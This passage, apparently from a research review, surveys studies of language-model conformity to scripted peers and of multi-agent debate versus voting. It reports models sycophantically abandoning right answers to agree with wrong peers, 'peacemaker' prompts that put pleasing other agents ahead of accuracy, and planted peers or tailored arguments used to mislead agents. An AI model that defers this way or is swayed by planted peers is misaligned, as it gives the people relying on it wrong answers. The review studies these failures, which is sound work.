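| Four wrong peers, each with a short reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

The table shows how often models replaced a right answer with the peers' wrong one. When four peers made plain statements, models that abandoned their answer switched to the exact answer the peers had named between 84% and 89% of the time. On SimpleQA, where models could have written any answer, they usually repeated the peers' words. If the longer prompt had only confused the models, their new answers would have been more varied.

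### Group size, dissent, reasons and certainty

One wrong peer had between half and two thirds of the effect of four on models. In people, one opponent had about a tenth of the effect of four, so a much smaller group seems to be enough to sway a model.

The newest models show a similar pattern. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, asked six of them, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, to fill a blank in a sentence 100 times. Each model then chose between the word it had used most and another it had also used fairly often. When one scripted participant chose the less frequent word, the model chose it 22 percentage points more often on average. With ten participants the increase was 49 points, almost all of which had already appeared with five. These shifts are not errors, since several words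 can fit the blank, but they show that current models still follow a group when they are undecided.

Replacing one of four wrong peers with a right one lowered conformity by 7.5 points on MMLU and 16 on SimpleQA. Part of this drop could come from having three wrong peers instead of four. But when Hussain and Nielbo replaced the fourth peer with one that gave a different wrong answer, Resistance on MMLU rose by only 1.5 points, too little to rule out chance. Models therefore seem to benefit from being shown the right answer and much less from dissent alone, whereas Asch's students benefited from both.

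One correct peer does not always help a model keep its right answer. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave each of 12 open models seven scripted peers and told it that they belonged to its own group. The models gave up 16.7% of their right answers when all seven peers were wrong and 16.4% when one was right. A single correct answer is perhaps easier to overlook among seven peers than among four.

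Adding a reason to each wrong answer raised conformity by two points on MMLU and hardly at all on GPQA, and only a little over half of the models became more likely to conform. This is weak evidence about how arguments affect conformity, because the reason was always that the answer "aligns with the standard interpretation", which is unrelated to the content of the question. But in the experiment by Abedini and colleagues, a tailored argument persuaded agents that a tool called "petFood" would send a text message.

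On every test, at least 21 of the 23 models were less persuaded by wrong peers when those peers said they were certain. Zhu and colleagues found the opposite in their smaller and older models, which conformed more to participants who said they were sure than to those who said "I think". The two studies also used different wording, and four assistants in a row declaring absolute certainty may look suspicious. Together, the results don't support a general rule about confident language.

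### Knowledge, size and lucky guesses

Models varied widely in how often they gave up right answers. Four wrong peers reversed 1.8% of Yi-1.5-34B's right answers on MMLU and 83.7% of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's. More accurate models conformed less, with a correlation of −0.64 on MMLU and −0.49 on GPQA. Model size had almost no correlation with conformity on MMLU and GPQA, and only a weak one on SimpleQA. Weng and colleagues had concluded that larger models are more independent, mainly by comparing members of the same family. Both findings can be true, because the larger model in a family is usually also the more accurate one.

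Models conform more on subjects they know less well, and this link is even stronger than the one between models. Averaged over the 23 models, conformity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.92 across the 57 MMLU subjects. On SimpleQA, models gave up right answers most often when the answer was a number (77.5%) or a date (74.4%), and less often when it was a person's name (59.8%). Hussain and Nielbo suggest that models conform most when nothing in the question helps them check the answer. Resistance on one kind of question doesn't guarantee resistance on another. Yi-1.5-34B, the steadiest model on both multiple-choice tests, gave up 63% of its right answers on SimpleQA.

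Some of the reversed answers were lucky guesses. On a four-option test, random guesses are wrong three times as often as they are right. The models got 63.1% of GPQA questions wrong, so if all those errors were failed guesses, they also guessed right on about 21% of questions, which is 57% of all their right answers. On MMLU, the same reasoning gives roughly 12%.

Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked separately at right answers that a model had kept against a single wrong peer, because these answers are more likely to reflect knowledge. Four wrong peers reversed 14.7% of them on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA, compared with 73.4% and 84.0% of the other right answers. The filter is rough, because it lets some guesses through and excludes known answers that one wrong peer can reverse. But guessing is unlikely to explain the substantial effect that remains.

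### The Resistance–Receptivity frontier

Suppose a model switched to its peers' answer with probability 0.4 on every question. Its Resistance would be 60% and its Receptivity 40%. The two would add up to 100% for any other fixed probability too, so a total above 100% means the model switches more readily when its peers are right.

On MMLU, the 23 models kept an average of 74.9% of their right answers (Resistance) and accepted 59.6% of corrections (Receptivity), for a total of 134.5%. They could partly distinguish good corrections from bad ones, probably because they tend to be less confident when they are wrong. On GPQA and SimpleQA, the totals were only 111% and 112%. Models accepted 94.3% of corrections on SimpleQA but kept 17.8% of their right answers.

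Hussain and Nielbo then tested four published methods of reducing conformity and two of their own. Five of the six methods required an immediate answer:

- Devil's Advocate, from Zhu and colleagues, makes one of the peers give a different wrong answer.
- Question Distillation, also theirs, originally replaced the list of peer answers with a short summary. The version in this test tells the model to focus on the question and ignore how the others framed their answers.
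- Empowered Persona, from Weng and colleagues, tells the model that it is a confident, independent expert.
- Reflection, also from BenchForm, asks the model to reconsider the question on its merits before answering.
- Anchored Reconsideration, a new method, tells the model to change its answer only if it can identify a specific reason why the peers are right.

| Method | Resistance, MMLU | Receptivity, MMLU | Resistance, GPQA | Receptivity, GPQA |
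|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | +1.5 | −3.7 | −0.7 | −3.7 |
| Question Distillation | +5.1 | −5.8 | +3.9 | −5.4 |
| Empowered Persona | +4.5 | −9.5 | +8.0 | −10.8 |
| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 | +8.3 | −16.0 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | +4.9 | −10.7 | +4.6 | −11.2 |

All five reduced Receptivity on both tests, and the average losses were mostly larger than the gains in Resistance. Reflection raised Resistance the most on MMLU, by 7.9 points, but lowered Receptivity by 15.3 points. Anchored Reconsideration did no better, although Hussain and Nielbo wrote it to make models judge each correction on its merits.

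When Resistance is plotted against Receptivity, the five methods and the original prompt lie close to a downward-sloping line, which Hussain and Nielbo call the Resistance–Receptivity frontier. On MMLU, Resistance rises by about half a point for each point of Receptivity lost. A straight line accounts for 80% to 90% of the variation in Resistance on the three tests. Six data points are few, but the same downward slope appears within 22 of the 23 models on MMLU and within every model on the other two tests.

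This is because a right group and a wrong group look the same to the model, as in the opening example of 1,001 and 1,009. An instruction can make the model less likely to switch answers, but it adds no information about whether the group is right. Doing better than the frontier requires other evidence about the answer.

### Reasoning as an independent check

The sixth method asked the model to reason step by step before answering, using up to 2,048 tokens (pieces of words). Over all of MMLU, it raised Resistance by 2.6 points and Receptivity by 2.2, but neither increase was clearly distinguishable from zero. The effect varied by subject. In 20 subjects, such as mathematics, physics and formal logic, a model can usually derive the answer, while the other 37, such as history and law, depend mainly on recall.

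| Questions | Change in Resistance | Change in Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, derivable subjects | +7.2 | +9.6 |
| MMLU, recall subjects | +0.9 | −1.3 |
| GPQA | +4.7 | −10.0 |
| SimpleQA | +5.9 | −7.3 |

Both measures clearly rose only on the derivable subjects. GPQA questions often have a derivation too, but these models rarely completed it correctly, and a wrong derivation made them reject peers who were right. SimpleQA questions had nothing to derive. On both benchmarks, reasoning had much the same effect as instructing the models to hold firm.

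Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects after seeing the pattern across the three tests, which makes the split less convincing than a prediction would be. The split is supported by a rater who knew only the written criterion and classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way, and by the difference appearing in each half of the subject list. The gain in Receptivity remains uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 19.2 points.

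It is also unclear how much of that gain came from listening to peers. The study classified questions by whether the models' immediate answers were right, and it had no condition in which a model reasoned without peers. A model might get a sum wrong when answering immediately, then get it right by working it out. This would count as accepting a correction, even if the model would have reached the same answer alone. The gain is just as useful to a developer who cares only about accuracy, but reasoning may be replacing corrections rather than helping models recognise them.

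Other results fit this account. In the tests by Soffer and colleagues, asking models to explain before answering cut conformity from 13.3% to 6.7%. They tested only wrong majorities, but they cite work by Qu, Fu and Hu in which reasoning also made models less likely to accept correct ones.

Hussain and Nielbo expect a search or a tool call to work on more kinds of questions than reasoning does, because the model would not need to complete the derivation itself. They have not tested this.

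### What the scripts leave out

These tests compare two separate conversations, one with peers and one without, so the model doesn't see the answer it gave alone. Resistance here therefore measures how much a model relies on its own knowledge over its peers' claims, not stubbornness in the strict sense of attachment to a first answer. In a debate, an agent usually sees its own earlier answer, which could make it less likely to change it. Live peers can also argue back and change their minds over several rounds, so flips in real debates need to be measured separately.

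The scripted errors may also be too easy to resist. On the multiple-choice tests, Hussain and Nielbo picked the peers' wrong option regardless of how tempting it was. Real models tend to make the same mistakes, so an agent often already finds a real peer's wrong answer plausible. In the fill-in-the-blank experiment, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou offered models words they had never written. Ten participants shifted the models' choices by 30 points towards a word close in meaning to the models' favourite, but did not shift them towards a word with a very different meaning. The committed minorities in the naming game showed a similar pattern.

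The 23-model study used one prompt for each condition and, where possible, switched off the models' built-in reasoning when asking for immediate answers. Its exact percentages might therefore change with different wording and may not carry over to newer models that reason by default.

### When firmness pays

A scripted test also can't show how often an agent's peers will be right, because the experimenter sets that rate. Whether a firmer agent is more accurate depends on the rate. Hussain and Nielbo don't calculate the rate at which firmer and less firm agents would be equally accurate, but it follows from their figures.

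Let $p$ be the agent's solo accuracy. Let $u$ be the chance that its peers are unanimously wrong when it is right, and $v$ the chance that they are unanimously right when it is wrong. Reflection saves 7.9 in every 100 right answers that face a unanimous wrong group, and loses 15.3 in every 100 corrections from a unanimous right one. It therefore changes the agent's accuracy, in percentage points, by

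$$7.9\,p\,u - 15.3\,(1-p)\,v$$

This is positive only if

$$\frac{u}{v} > 1.94\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

With a solo accuracy of 0.75, $u/v$ must exceed about 0.65. The threshold falls from 1.94 for an agent that is right half the time to 0.22 for one that is right 90% of the time, because a more accurate agent has more right answers to protect and fewer wrong ones to correct. For Reflection to help, then, an agent must be right in about two thirds of the cases where it disagrees with a unanimous group and one of the two sides is right.

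That is rarely true when the peers are honest and as capable as the agent. Suppose the agent and its four peers each answer yes/no questions with 75% accuracy and make independent errors. Then $u$ is 0.25⁴, or 0.004, and $v$ is 0.75⁴, or 0.316. Real errors are correlated, so suppose instead that each agent is right 95% of the time on an easy half of the questions and 55% of the time on a hard half. All four peers are then wrong together more often, and they unanimously correct a wrong agent less often, but $u/v$ is still only 0.09.

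| Peers | u | v | u/v | Effect of Reflection on the agent's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, independent errors | 0.004 | 0.316 | 0.01 | −1.2 points |
| Honest, same questions hard for all | 0.015 | 0.164 | 0.09 | −0.5 points |
| As above, but all four planted and wrong on 20% of questions | 0.212 | 0.131 | 1.6 | +0.8 points |
| Always planted and wrong | 1 | 0 | none | +5.9 points |

In the third case, an attacker controls all four peers on a fifth of the questions. Reflection would reach its break-even point if the attacker controlled them on only about 8%. These calculations apply the average effects on MMLU to simpler yes/no questions, and those averages are uncertain. At $p = 0.75$, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.33 to 1.4 if we take the least and most favourable ends of both 95% intervals. Both honest groups fall well below that range.

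An agent can still be justified in holding firm against honest peers if they share a misconception. Suppose all five agents have an accuracy of only 0.4 on a set of yes/no questions, with independent errors. An agent that disagrees with all four others is then right 77% of the time, which is above the two-thirds mark. However, a developer seldom knows in advance which questions the agents will usually get wrong.

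The calculation matters most when the agent's answer becomes the output, as it does for a hub or the last agent in a pipeline. In a majority vote of five, one agent facing four that agree cannot change the immediate result, whether it holds firm or not.

Among the methods in the 23-model study, only reasoning on derivable subjects avoids the trade-off between keeping right answers and accepting corrections. It increased both, so based on the average estimates, it would make an agent more accurate whatever the mix of right and wrong peers.

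## Why debate among equal agents adds little to a vote

In a debate among copies of one model, each agent's peers are on average exactly as accurate as the agent itself, unlike scripted peers. Yilun Du and colleagues introduced the standard procedure for such debates in 2023, and researchers typically run it for two or three rounds. Choi and colleagues prompt each agent with its peers' full responses, not just their final answers, and instruct it to use them "carefully as additional advice".

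A debate that ends in a vote could gain accuracy from the exchange of arguments or from counting several answers. To separate these effects, Choi and colleagues modeled the exchange mathematically and compared real debates with votes on the agents' first answers.

### Debate as a growing tally

In the model, each agent keeps a count for every possible answer. To answer a question, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, then picks an answer using those probabilities. The probability drawn for each answer averages out to that answer's share of the total count, and it varies less when the counts are large. An agent with counts of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one is therefore right 60% of the time. The right answer's share of the total count, here 0.6, is the agent's belief in it.

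After each round, the agent adds one count for every answer it sees, including its own. If four of five agents gave the right answer, its counts become 7 for the right answer and 3 for the wrong one, and its belief in the right answer rises to 0.7. If only one agent did, the counts become 4 and 6, and its belief falls to 0.4.

To find the average effect of a round, let $A$ be the total of an agent's counts and $p$ its belief in the right answer, so that $pA$ of its counts are for the right answer. The agent sees $n$ answers. The expected number of right ones is the sum of the beliefs of the agents that gave them. If those beliefs average $p$, the sum is $np$, and the agent's expected new belief is

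$$\frac{pA+np}{A+n} = p$$

An agent's expected belief after a round of debate is the same as its belief before the round. The same is true of every later round, so debate neither helps nor harms an agent on average. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. Another example is a gambler's fortune in a fair game, which changes with each bet but is not expected to rise or fall.

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) compares debate among agents to drawing coloured balls from an urn and adding more balls of the colours drawn. Each answer adds one ball, whether it is right or wrong.

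The proof's symmetry assumption is that each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads, itself included. This holds when identical agents all read one another, because they start with the same tally and add the same answers. It can fail in a sparse network. Suppose four agents form a ring, and each starts with one count for the right answer and one against, then reads itself and its two neighbours. If only one agent answers correctly, the agent opposite doesn't see that answer. Its belief falls to 0.2, while the other three agents' beliefs fall to 0.4. In the next round, its expected belief rises to 0.25 and that of its two neighbours falls to 0.375. The group's expected average stays at 0.35 because every agent has the same number of readers.

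### Where stubbornness enters

A large starting tally makes an agent stubborn. If the tally starts at a total of $A$, the agent's starting belief keeps a weight of $A/(A+n)$ after one round with $n$ answers. This weight shrinks as the debate continues, unlike the fixed $\theta$ of the Friedkin-Johnsen model. With $A = 5$ and five answers per round, the weight is 50% after one round and 17% after five. The agent also moves less in each new round, because each new set of answers is a smaller part of its tally.

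The table shows how one round of debate affects five identical agents that each start with a belief of 0.6 in the right answer to a yes/no question.

| Starting total of counts | Weight kept on starting belief | Expected belief | Standard deviation of belief | Accuracy of a vote after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.646 |
| 5 | 50% | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.667 |
| 50 | 91% | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.682 |
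| Unlimited (fully stubborn) | 100% | 0.60 | 0 | 0.683 |

Stubbornness reduces the spread of outcomes without changing the expected belief. On questions where the agents start at 0.6, it still makes the vote slightly more accurate, because a majority vote loses more accuracy from a fall in belief than it gains from an equal rise. The vote's accuracy drops by 18 points if belief falls to 0.5 and goes up by 15 if belief rises to 0.7. On questions where the agents start at 0.4, the vote gains more from a rise than it loses from an equal fall, so a round of debate with a starting total of 5 raises its accuracy from 0.317 to 0.333.

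If agents differ in both stubbornness and accuracy, the average belief is no longer expected to stay constant. If one agent starts at 0.8 with a total of 95, and the other four start at 0.55 with totals of 5, the average is 0.6. After one round, the stubborn agent is expected to be at 0.79 and the others at 0.575, which raises the expected average to 0.618. If the stubborn agent instead starts at 0.4 and the others at 0.65, the expected average falls from 0.6 to 0.582. The neutral result therefore applies to equal agents, and we can infer little from it about groups in which the most stubborn agents are also the most or least accurate.

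### Copying a peer or following the majority

Agents that settle on a single answer can lose more of the vote's advantage than agents that keep a tally. How much they lose depends on whose answer they adopt. The table compares rules for five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time when working alone.

| What the agents do after answering alone | Average individual accuracy | Group accuracy |
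|---|---|---|
| Keep their answers | 0.600 | 0.683 |
| Copy a random member once, all at the same time | 0.600 | 0.635 |
| Copy random members until all agree | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Adopt the first-round majority | 0.683 | 0.683 |

The last two rules both end in complete agreement, so they differ in group accuracy because of how agents defer, not how much. An agent that copies a random peer uses only one answer, while an agent that adopts the majority answer uses all five. Making random copiers keep their answers half the time would only delay the loss, as inertia does in the averaging models. On questions with a solo accuracy of 0.4, random copying is better, with a final accuracy of 0.4 compared with 0.317 for following the majority.

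Following the majority also makes a debate look more useful than it is. Each agent switches from a wrong answer to the right one 19% of the time and from the right answer to a wrong one 11% of the time, so average individual accuracy rises by eight points. But the group is exactly as accurate as a vote on the first answers. An experimenter who counts switches, or compares debate only with a single agent, would credit the discussion with a gain that a vote would have produced without it.

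### Votes and debates on seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues tested groups of five agents on arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, two tests of common sense, and a task in which the agents choose the more helpful or less harmful of two texts. They tested fully connected debates, sparsely connected debates, and a version in which a central agent combines the others' responses. A vote on the agents' first answers had an average accuracy of 76.9% with Qwen2.5-7B and 72.4% with Llama 3.1 8B, and no form of debate matched the vote on average.

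| Debate | Qwen, 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 5 rounds | Llama, 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 73.8% | 71.1% | 70.5% | 69.3% | 67.9% | 67.6% |
| Sparse | 73.3% | 72.2% | 71.6% | 69.9% | 67.9% | 67.5% |
| Central agent | 65.5% | 66.1% | 66.7% | 60.9% | 60.5% | 56.7% |

The averages for Qwen depend heavily on 100 arithmetic questions, on which the vote scored 99% and the two-round fully connected debate scored 76%. Without arithmetic, the vote averages 73.2% and the debate 73.4%. The debate was ahead by one to three points on four of the other six benchmarks, too small a lead to be sure of with only 126 to 300 questions per benchmark. Longer debates scored lower than the vote even without arithmetic, averaging 71.8% after three rounds and 71.1% after five.

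To test the martingale prediction, Choi and colleagues tracked the mean accuracy of individual Qwen agents across the five rounds of the fully connected debates. They describe the results as essentially flat, which is accurate for four benchmarks, where the mean changed by at most about one point. But mean accuracy fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic, and by four to five points each on arithmetic and school mathematics.

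Accuracy on arithmetic changed more before the first of those measurements. Single agents averaged 81%, but the debating agents averaged only 54% in round 1. A neutral exchange would not cause such a drop. The agents may have abandoned right answers, or reading several worked solutions may have kept them from finishing their own within the 512-token limit.

The way researchers extract answers from responses can also change which method scores higher. When Choi and colleagues told agents to end their responses to school mathematics problems with the answer in a fixed format, the vote scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%. When they used the extraction method of Du and colleagues, which sometimes marked correct responses as wrong, the vote scored 67.0% and debate 75.3%. Some early evidence for debate may therefore reflect clearer formatting after a round of revision.

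These are small models from 2024, but Choi and colleagues also ran a few tests on larger ones. With Qwen2.5-32B, the vote scored 94.3% on school mathematics and the two-round debate 94.0%. With three GPT-4 agents, the vote and the two-round debate scored within about one point of each other on all four benchmarks. When they gave Qwen2.5-7B agents different professional roles, debate scored about two points higher than the vote on medicine and 13 points lower on school mathematics.

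### Protecting right answers

If neutral exchange adds nothing, debate can improve accuracy only if it is biased towards the truth. To test how much accuracy such a bias could add, Choi and colleagues locked in each correct answer for the rest of the debate, while agents with wrong answers continued to revise. In the terms used for scripted peers, this makes Resistance perfect without reducing Receptivity.

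They also tested two rules that do not require an answer key. Under one, an agent keeps its answer if it matched the majority in the previous round. Under the other, each agent adopts the previous majority answer with 30% probability.

| Fully connected debate with Qwen2.5-7B, five rounds | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 70.8% |
| Keep an answer that matches the majority | 75.2% |
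| Adopt the majority answer 30% of the time | 75.8% |
| Lock in right answers | 82.9% |

The ordinary debate scores 70.8% here and 70.5% in the main comparison because the paper's tables give slightly different results for formal logic.

Locking in right answers raises accuracy to 82.9%, six points above the 76.9% of a plain vote, but part of that gain comes from repeated attempts. An agent that guessed at random each time on a yes/no question would be right at least once in six attempts 98% of the time, and locking would preserve that right answer. The 82.9% therefore overstates what agents with better judgement could achieve through discussion.

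Both majority rules improved on ordinary debate's average, but neither reached the plain vote's average in any version tested. They mainly prevent the discussion from undoing the vote. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) proposes a gentler version that shows agents the previous majority answer and lets them decide what to do with it.

Any rule that protects the majority answer also protects it when it is wrong. *Minority Sentinel* (Chuan He, 2026) found that in debates among three different models on six benchmarks, the minority was right in roughly one in four cases where the agents disagreed. Overturning the majority only when the minority was right would have raised accuracy by about ten points. A classifier trained on the debate records recovered some of that gain, and 81% of the majority answers it overturned were wrong.

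### A theorem in favour of debate

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, reach the opposite conclusion with a different model. They assume that each agent interprets a task through a hidden "concept", such as a particular reading of the question, and that one concept is true. After reading its peers' responses, an agent uses Bayes' rule to work out which concept probably produced them, then answers according to its updated beliefs.

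The theorem requires at least one correct "seed", a first response that is more likely under the true concept than under any other. Hu and colleagues argue that the seed moves the agents' beliefs towards the true concept, that the agents' accuracy rises every round, and that the debate eventually beats a vote on the first answers.

Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, consider the two theorems compatible. They take debate to be neutral when agents are symmetric and corrective when a seed is present. But a seed cannot fully explain the difference, because groups in Choi and colleagues' model usually contain right answers too. If five independent agents each have a 0.6 chance of being right, at least one starts with the right answer about 99% of the time, and debate is still neutral.

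More importantly, the two models differ in how strongly a right answer influences other agents. In the tally model, right and wrong answers each add one count. In Hu and colleagues' model, agents can judge how well a response fits the true concept, so good reasoning can influence them more than bad reasoning. Later papers give right answers a similar advantage in the tally model, through confidence scores or training for debate, and prove that expected belief in the right answer then rises.

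Hu and colleagues' proof also has gaps, because one seed does not guarantee progress if the other responses are misleading. Suppose one correct response is three times as likely under the true concept as under a false one, and each of four wrong responses is three times as likely under the false concept. An agent that starts with even odds and reads all five ends with odds of $3\times(1/3)^4$, or 1 to 27, on the true concept. Five uninformative responses, with no seed among them, would have left the odds even.

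The comparison with voting is even weaker. The proof shows at most that debate raises the average accuracy of individual agents. It treats the gap between that average and the accuracy of the first vote as minor, and as negligible in large groups. For independent agents who each have an accuracy of 0.6, the gap is 0.083 in a group of five and approaches 0.4 as the group grows. Debate must raise individual accuracy by more than this gap to beat the vote, and the proof does not guarantee that it will.

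The experiments in the same paper are more favourable to debate than those of Choi and colleagues. Seven agents judged other models' responses or answered factual and reasoning questions, then debated for up to ten rounds. Debate beat the first vote in 15 of 22 comparisons, lost in six and tied in one. The average gain was only 0.3 points, and most differences were smaller than the margins of error.

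Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest of the models, gained from debate on all six benchmarks, by 2.1 points on average. It may have been better at recognising a good argument, but extra computation might also explain the gain, since the debates could use up to ten times as many responses as the vote. On one benchmark, the seven agents in most groups were either all right or all wrong by the second round, so their agreement was weak evidence that they were correct.

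### Tests from 2026

Newer studies have given voting and debate the same inference budget. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared a three-round debate among three agents, all using the same small model, with a vote among nine independent answers from that model. Debate beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three benchmarks. It had no clear advantage over the nine-answer vote on any benchmark and scored 2.3 points lower on CommonsenseQA. During debate, agents switched from wrong answers to right ones more often than the reverse, but this also happens when agents simply follow the majority.

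*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate did slightly better than voting on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out. Debate could therefore still help on particular questions, if a system could identify them in advance.

Reading peers also takes up space that an agent could use to reason. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, studied agents whose reading and writing share one window of $W$ tokens. If the question takes $q$ tokens, fixed instructions take $c$ and each peer's message takes $m$, an agent in a group of $n$ has

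$$g = W-q-c-(n-1)\,m$$

tokens left for its own reasoning. With a window of 2,000 tokens, 200 for the question and instructions, and 300 per message, an agent in a group of five has 600 tokens left. An agent that only votes has 1,800. With seven agents, the messages fill the window completely.

Across five open models and four reasoning tasks, voting matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 combinations of context window size and group size, and debate was significantly ahead in only 0.5%. Voting's advantage was largest in small windows and nearly disappeared in large ones. Nguyen and colleagues note that debate beat voting in a 2026 study by Wunderlich and colleagues when each agent had its own window, so the result may not apply where context is plentiful.

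The neutral result may not apply to open-ended work either. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that the proof assumes a fixed list of possible answers, whereas a story or essay has no such list and can improve by degrees. However, in a small test on news summaries, Choi and colleagues found almost no change in quality over three rounds of debate.

None of these accuracy tests covers the strongest current models, and models that reason at length before answering may debate differently. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that a reasoning version of Qwen3-8B changed its answers in 2.2% to 6.1% of cases, compared with 42% to 90% for models of similar size that don't reason first. On a hard subset of MMLU, debate raised the reasoning model's accuracy from 86% in the first round to 90%, while revising alone raised it to 87%. The debate used almost 15 times as many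 tokens as a single agent, which scored 85%.

Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, found similar firmness in groups that included GPT-5.6 models. The agents debated political and social questions with no correct answer, and their final choice matched their first in 92% to 97% of comparisons. Instructions to be friendly or hostile greatly changed how much agreement the agents expressed but rarely changed their choices. If agents are equally firm on factual questions, debate can do little to improve or reduce accuracy. When only 5% of answers change, average individual accuracy can rise or fall by at most five percentage points.

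## How answers change in live debates

In a live debate, all the agents can revise their answers and they make their own mistakes, unlike scripted peers, whose answers stay fixed and whose mistakes are chosen by an experimenter. Several research groups have counted how often agents change their answers in live debates. A few have also varied how readily the agents agree, which is the closest thing to a direct experiment on stubbornness.

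### Making debaters more or less agreeable

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, study sycophancy, which they define in debates as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agent's task. They wrote eight prompts, ranging from "troublemaker" (level 1) to "peacemaker" (level 8). The level 1 prompt tells an agent to put accuracy first even if it has to disagree, while the level 8 prompt tells it that its main goal is to please the other agents, even if accuracy suffers. Groups of two or three agents, running on Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, debated for five rounds on CommonsenseQA and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question.

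Yao and colleagues' main measure, the disagreement collapse rate, is the share of questions that end without every agent being right, counting only questions on which the agents initially disagree and at least one is right. They also count how often an agent gives up a right answer during a disagreement, and they use GPT-5 mini to score how much each agent echoes the others, from 0 to 100.

Pairs of Qwen agents with no agreeableness prompt had a collapse rate of 82% on CommonsenseQA. Tossing a coin between one right and one wrong answer would have given a rate of 50%. But the measure also counts disagreements that never end, so both stubborn and agreeable agents can produce a high rate.

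| Two agents on CommonsenseQA | Two Qwen agents | One Qwen and one Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Best single agent, no debate | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| Debate without an agreeableness prompt | 83.6% | 81.0% |
| Least accurate combination of levels | 82.0% (both peacemakers) | 79.0% |
| Most accurate combination of levels | 83.9% | 82.1% (both troublemakers) |

The Qwen pair did worst when both agents were peacemakers, and the mixed pair did best when both were troublemakers. But even the best combinations were less accurate than a single agent. Tuning agreeableness also helped little compared with a debate that had no agreeableness prompt. Out of 1,221 questions, the best of 45 combinations for the Qwen pair got three more right, and the best of 81 for the mixed pair got 13 more. Gains this small could be luck, given how many combinations were tried. Agreeableness levels mattered more on MMLU-Pro, where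 the best and worst combinations differed by up to 5.9 points.

Yao and colleagues recommend mixing peacemakers with troublemakers, partly because a group of three did best on CommonsenseQA with one peacemaker and two troublemakers. The evidence for mixing is weak because the differences were small and the best Qwen–Llama pair contained no peacemaker. There is more consistent evidence that making every agent a peacemaker hurts accuracy.

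Groups of three did better than pairs. Three Qwen agents with no agreeableness prompt scored 72.1% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 66.5% for one agent. It is unclear whether debate produced the gain, because there was no comparison with a vote on the agents' first answers.

Yao and colleagues also tested a judge that chose between the debaters' answers. Making the judge more agreeable hardly changed accuracy, which stayed at about 86% to 87% on CommonsenseQA. This is weak evidence about the effect of deference in a judge, because a judge cannot defer to both debaters when they disagree.

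Agents that gave up more right answers also had higher echoing scores, with a correlation of 0.90. Some of this correlation is built in, because dropping a right answer for a peer's wrong one raises both measures.

Prompts of this kind may also change what agents say more than what they choose. In the debates Qian studied, same-model agents reported strong agreement 76 to 82 percentage points more often under friendly instructions than under hostile ones, but their final choices rarely changed. An agreeableness level therefore does not measure $\theta$.

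### Is there a best level of agreement?

In their original study of debate, *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), Yilun Du and colleagues compared two prompts that led agents to trust their own answers to different degrees. The more stubborn agents debated for longer and reached better final answers.

In *Should we be going MAD?*, Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023) varied agreement in finer steps by telling GPT-3.5 agents to agree with the others a given percentage of the time, from 0% to 100%. Their main test used a debate in which an "angel" answers, a "devil" normally argues against it, and a judge decides.

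As the level of agreement increased, accuracy rose on two sets of medical questions but fell on 50 arithmetic questions that each had a tempting wrong answer. On 376 medical exam questions, adjusting the level improved the angel–devil debate by about 15% and the standard procedure by about 5%, but hardly affected a third type of debate. On a larger set of medical questions, setting the level to 90% turned the angel–devil debate from the least accurate method into the most accurate.

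The best agreement level was high for medicine and low for the arithmetic questions, so these results do not point to one intermediate optimum. A second agent that agrees preserves the first agent's answer, which helps only if that answer is usually right. A single agent was right on about half of the arithmetic questions, no better than guessing between the two options. The medical result also exaggerates the value of deference, because the devil normally contradicts even right answers, and telling it to agree mostly removes that handicap. The 90% agreement setting also worked well with GPT-4 but not with Mixtral 8x7B.

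### How often agents flip

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) ran two-round debates among three agents, using ten combinations of GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They compared the final vote with a vote on the first answers. Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of 30 comparisons, including all ten on CommonsenseQA. On average, accuracy fell by 3.4 points on both CommonsenseQA and MMLU and rose by 0.3 points on school mathematics.

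The largest loss in accuracy was on MMLU, where a group of one Llama agent and two Mistral agents fell from 40% to 28%. The largest gain was on the same test, where a group with one agent of each model rose from 57.8% to 63.4%. Each figure is an average over five samples of 100 questions, so changes of a point or two mean little.

Across these debates, agents made more harmful flips than corrective ones. Harmful flips were most common when no peer shared the agent's answer. Wynn and colleagues also promised the agents a payoff for correct answers, but this did not reduce harmful flips.

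*The Cost of Consensus* reports flip rates for larger groups, in which ten copies of one model debated for three rounds. GSM-Hard contains school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard covers difficult subjects such as college physics and formal logic.

| Task and model | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 6.9% | 18.8% | 73% |
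| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 10.9% | 8.0% | 42% |
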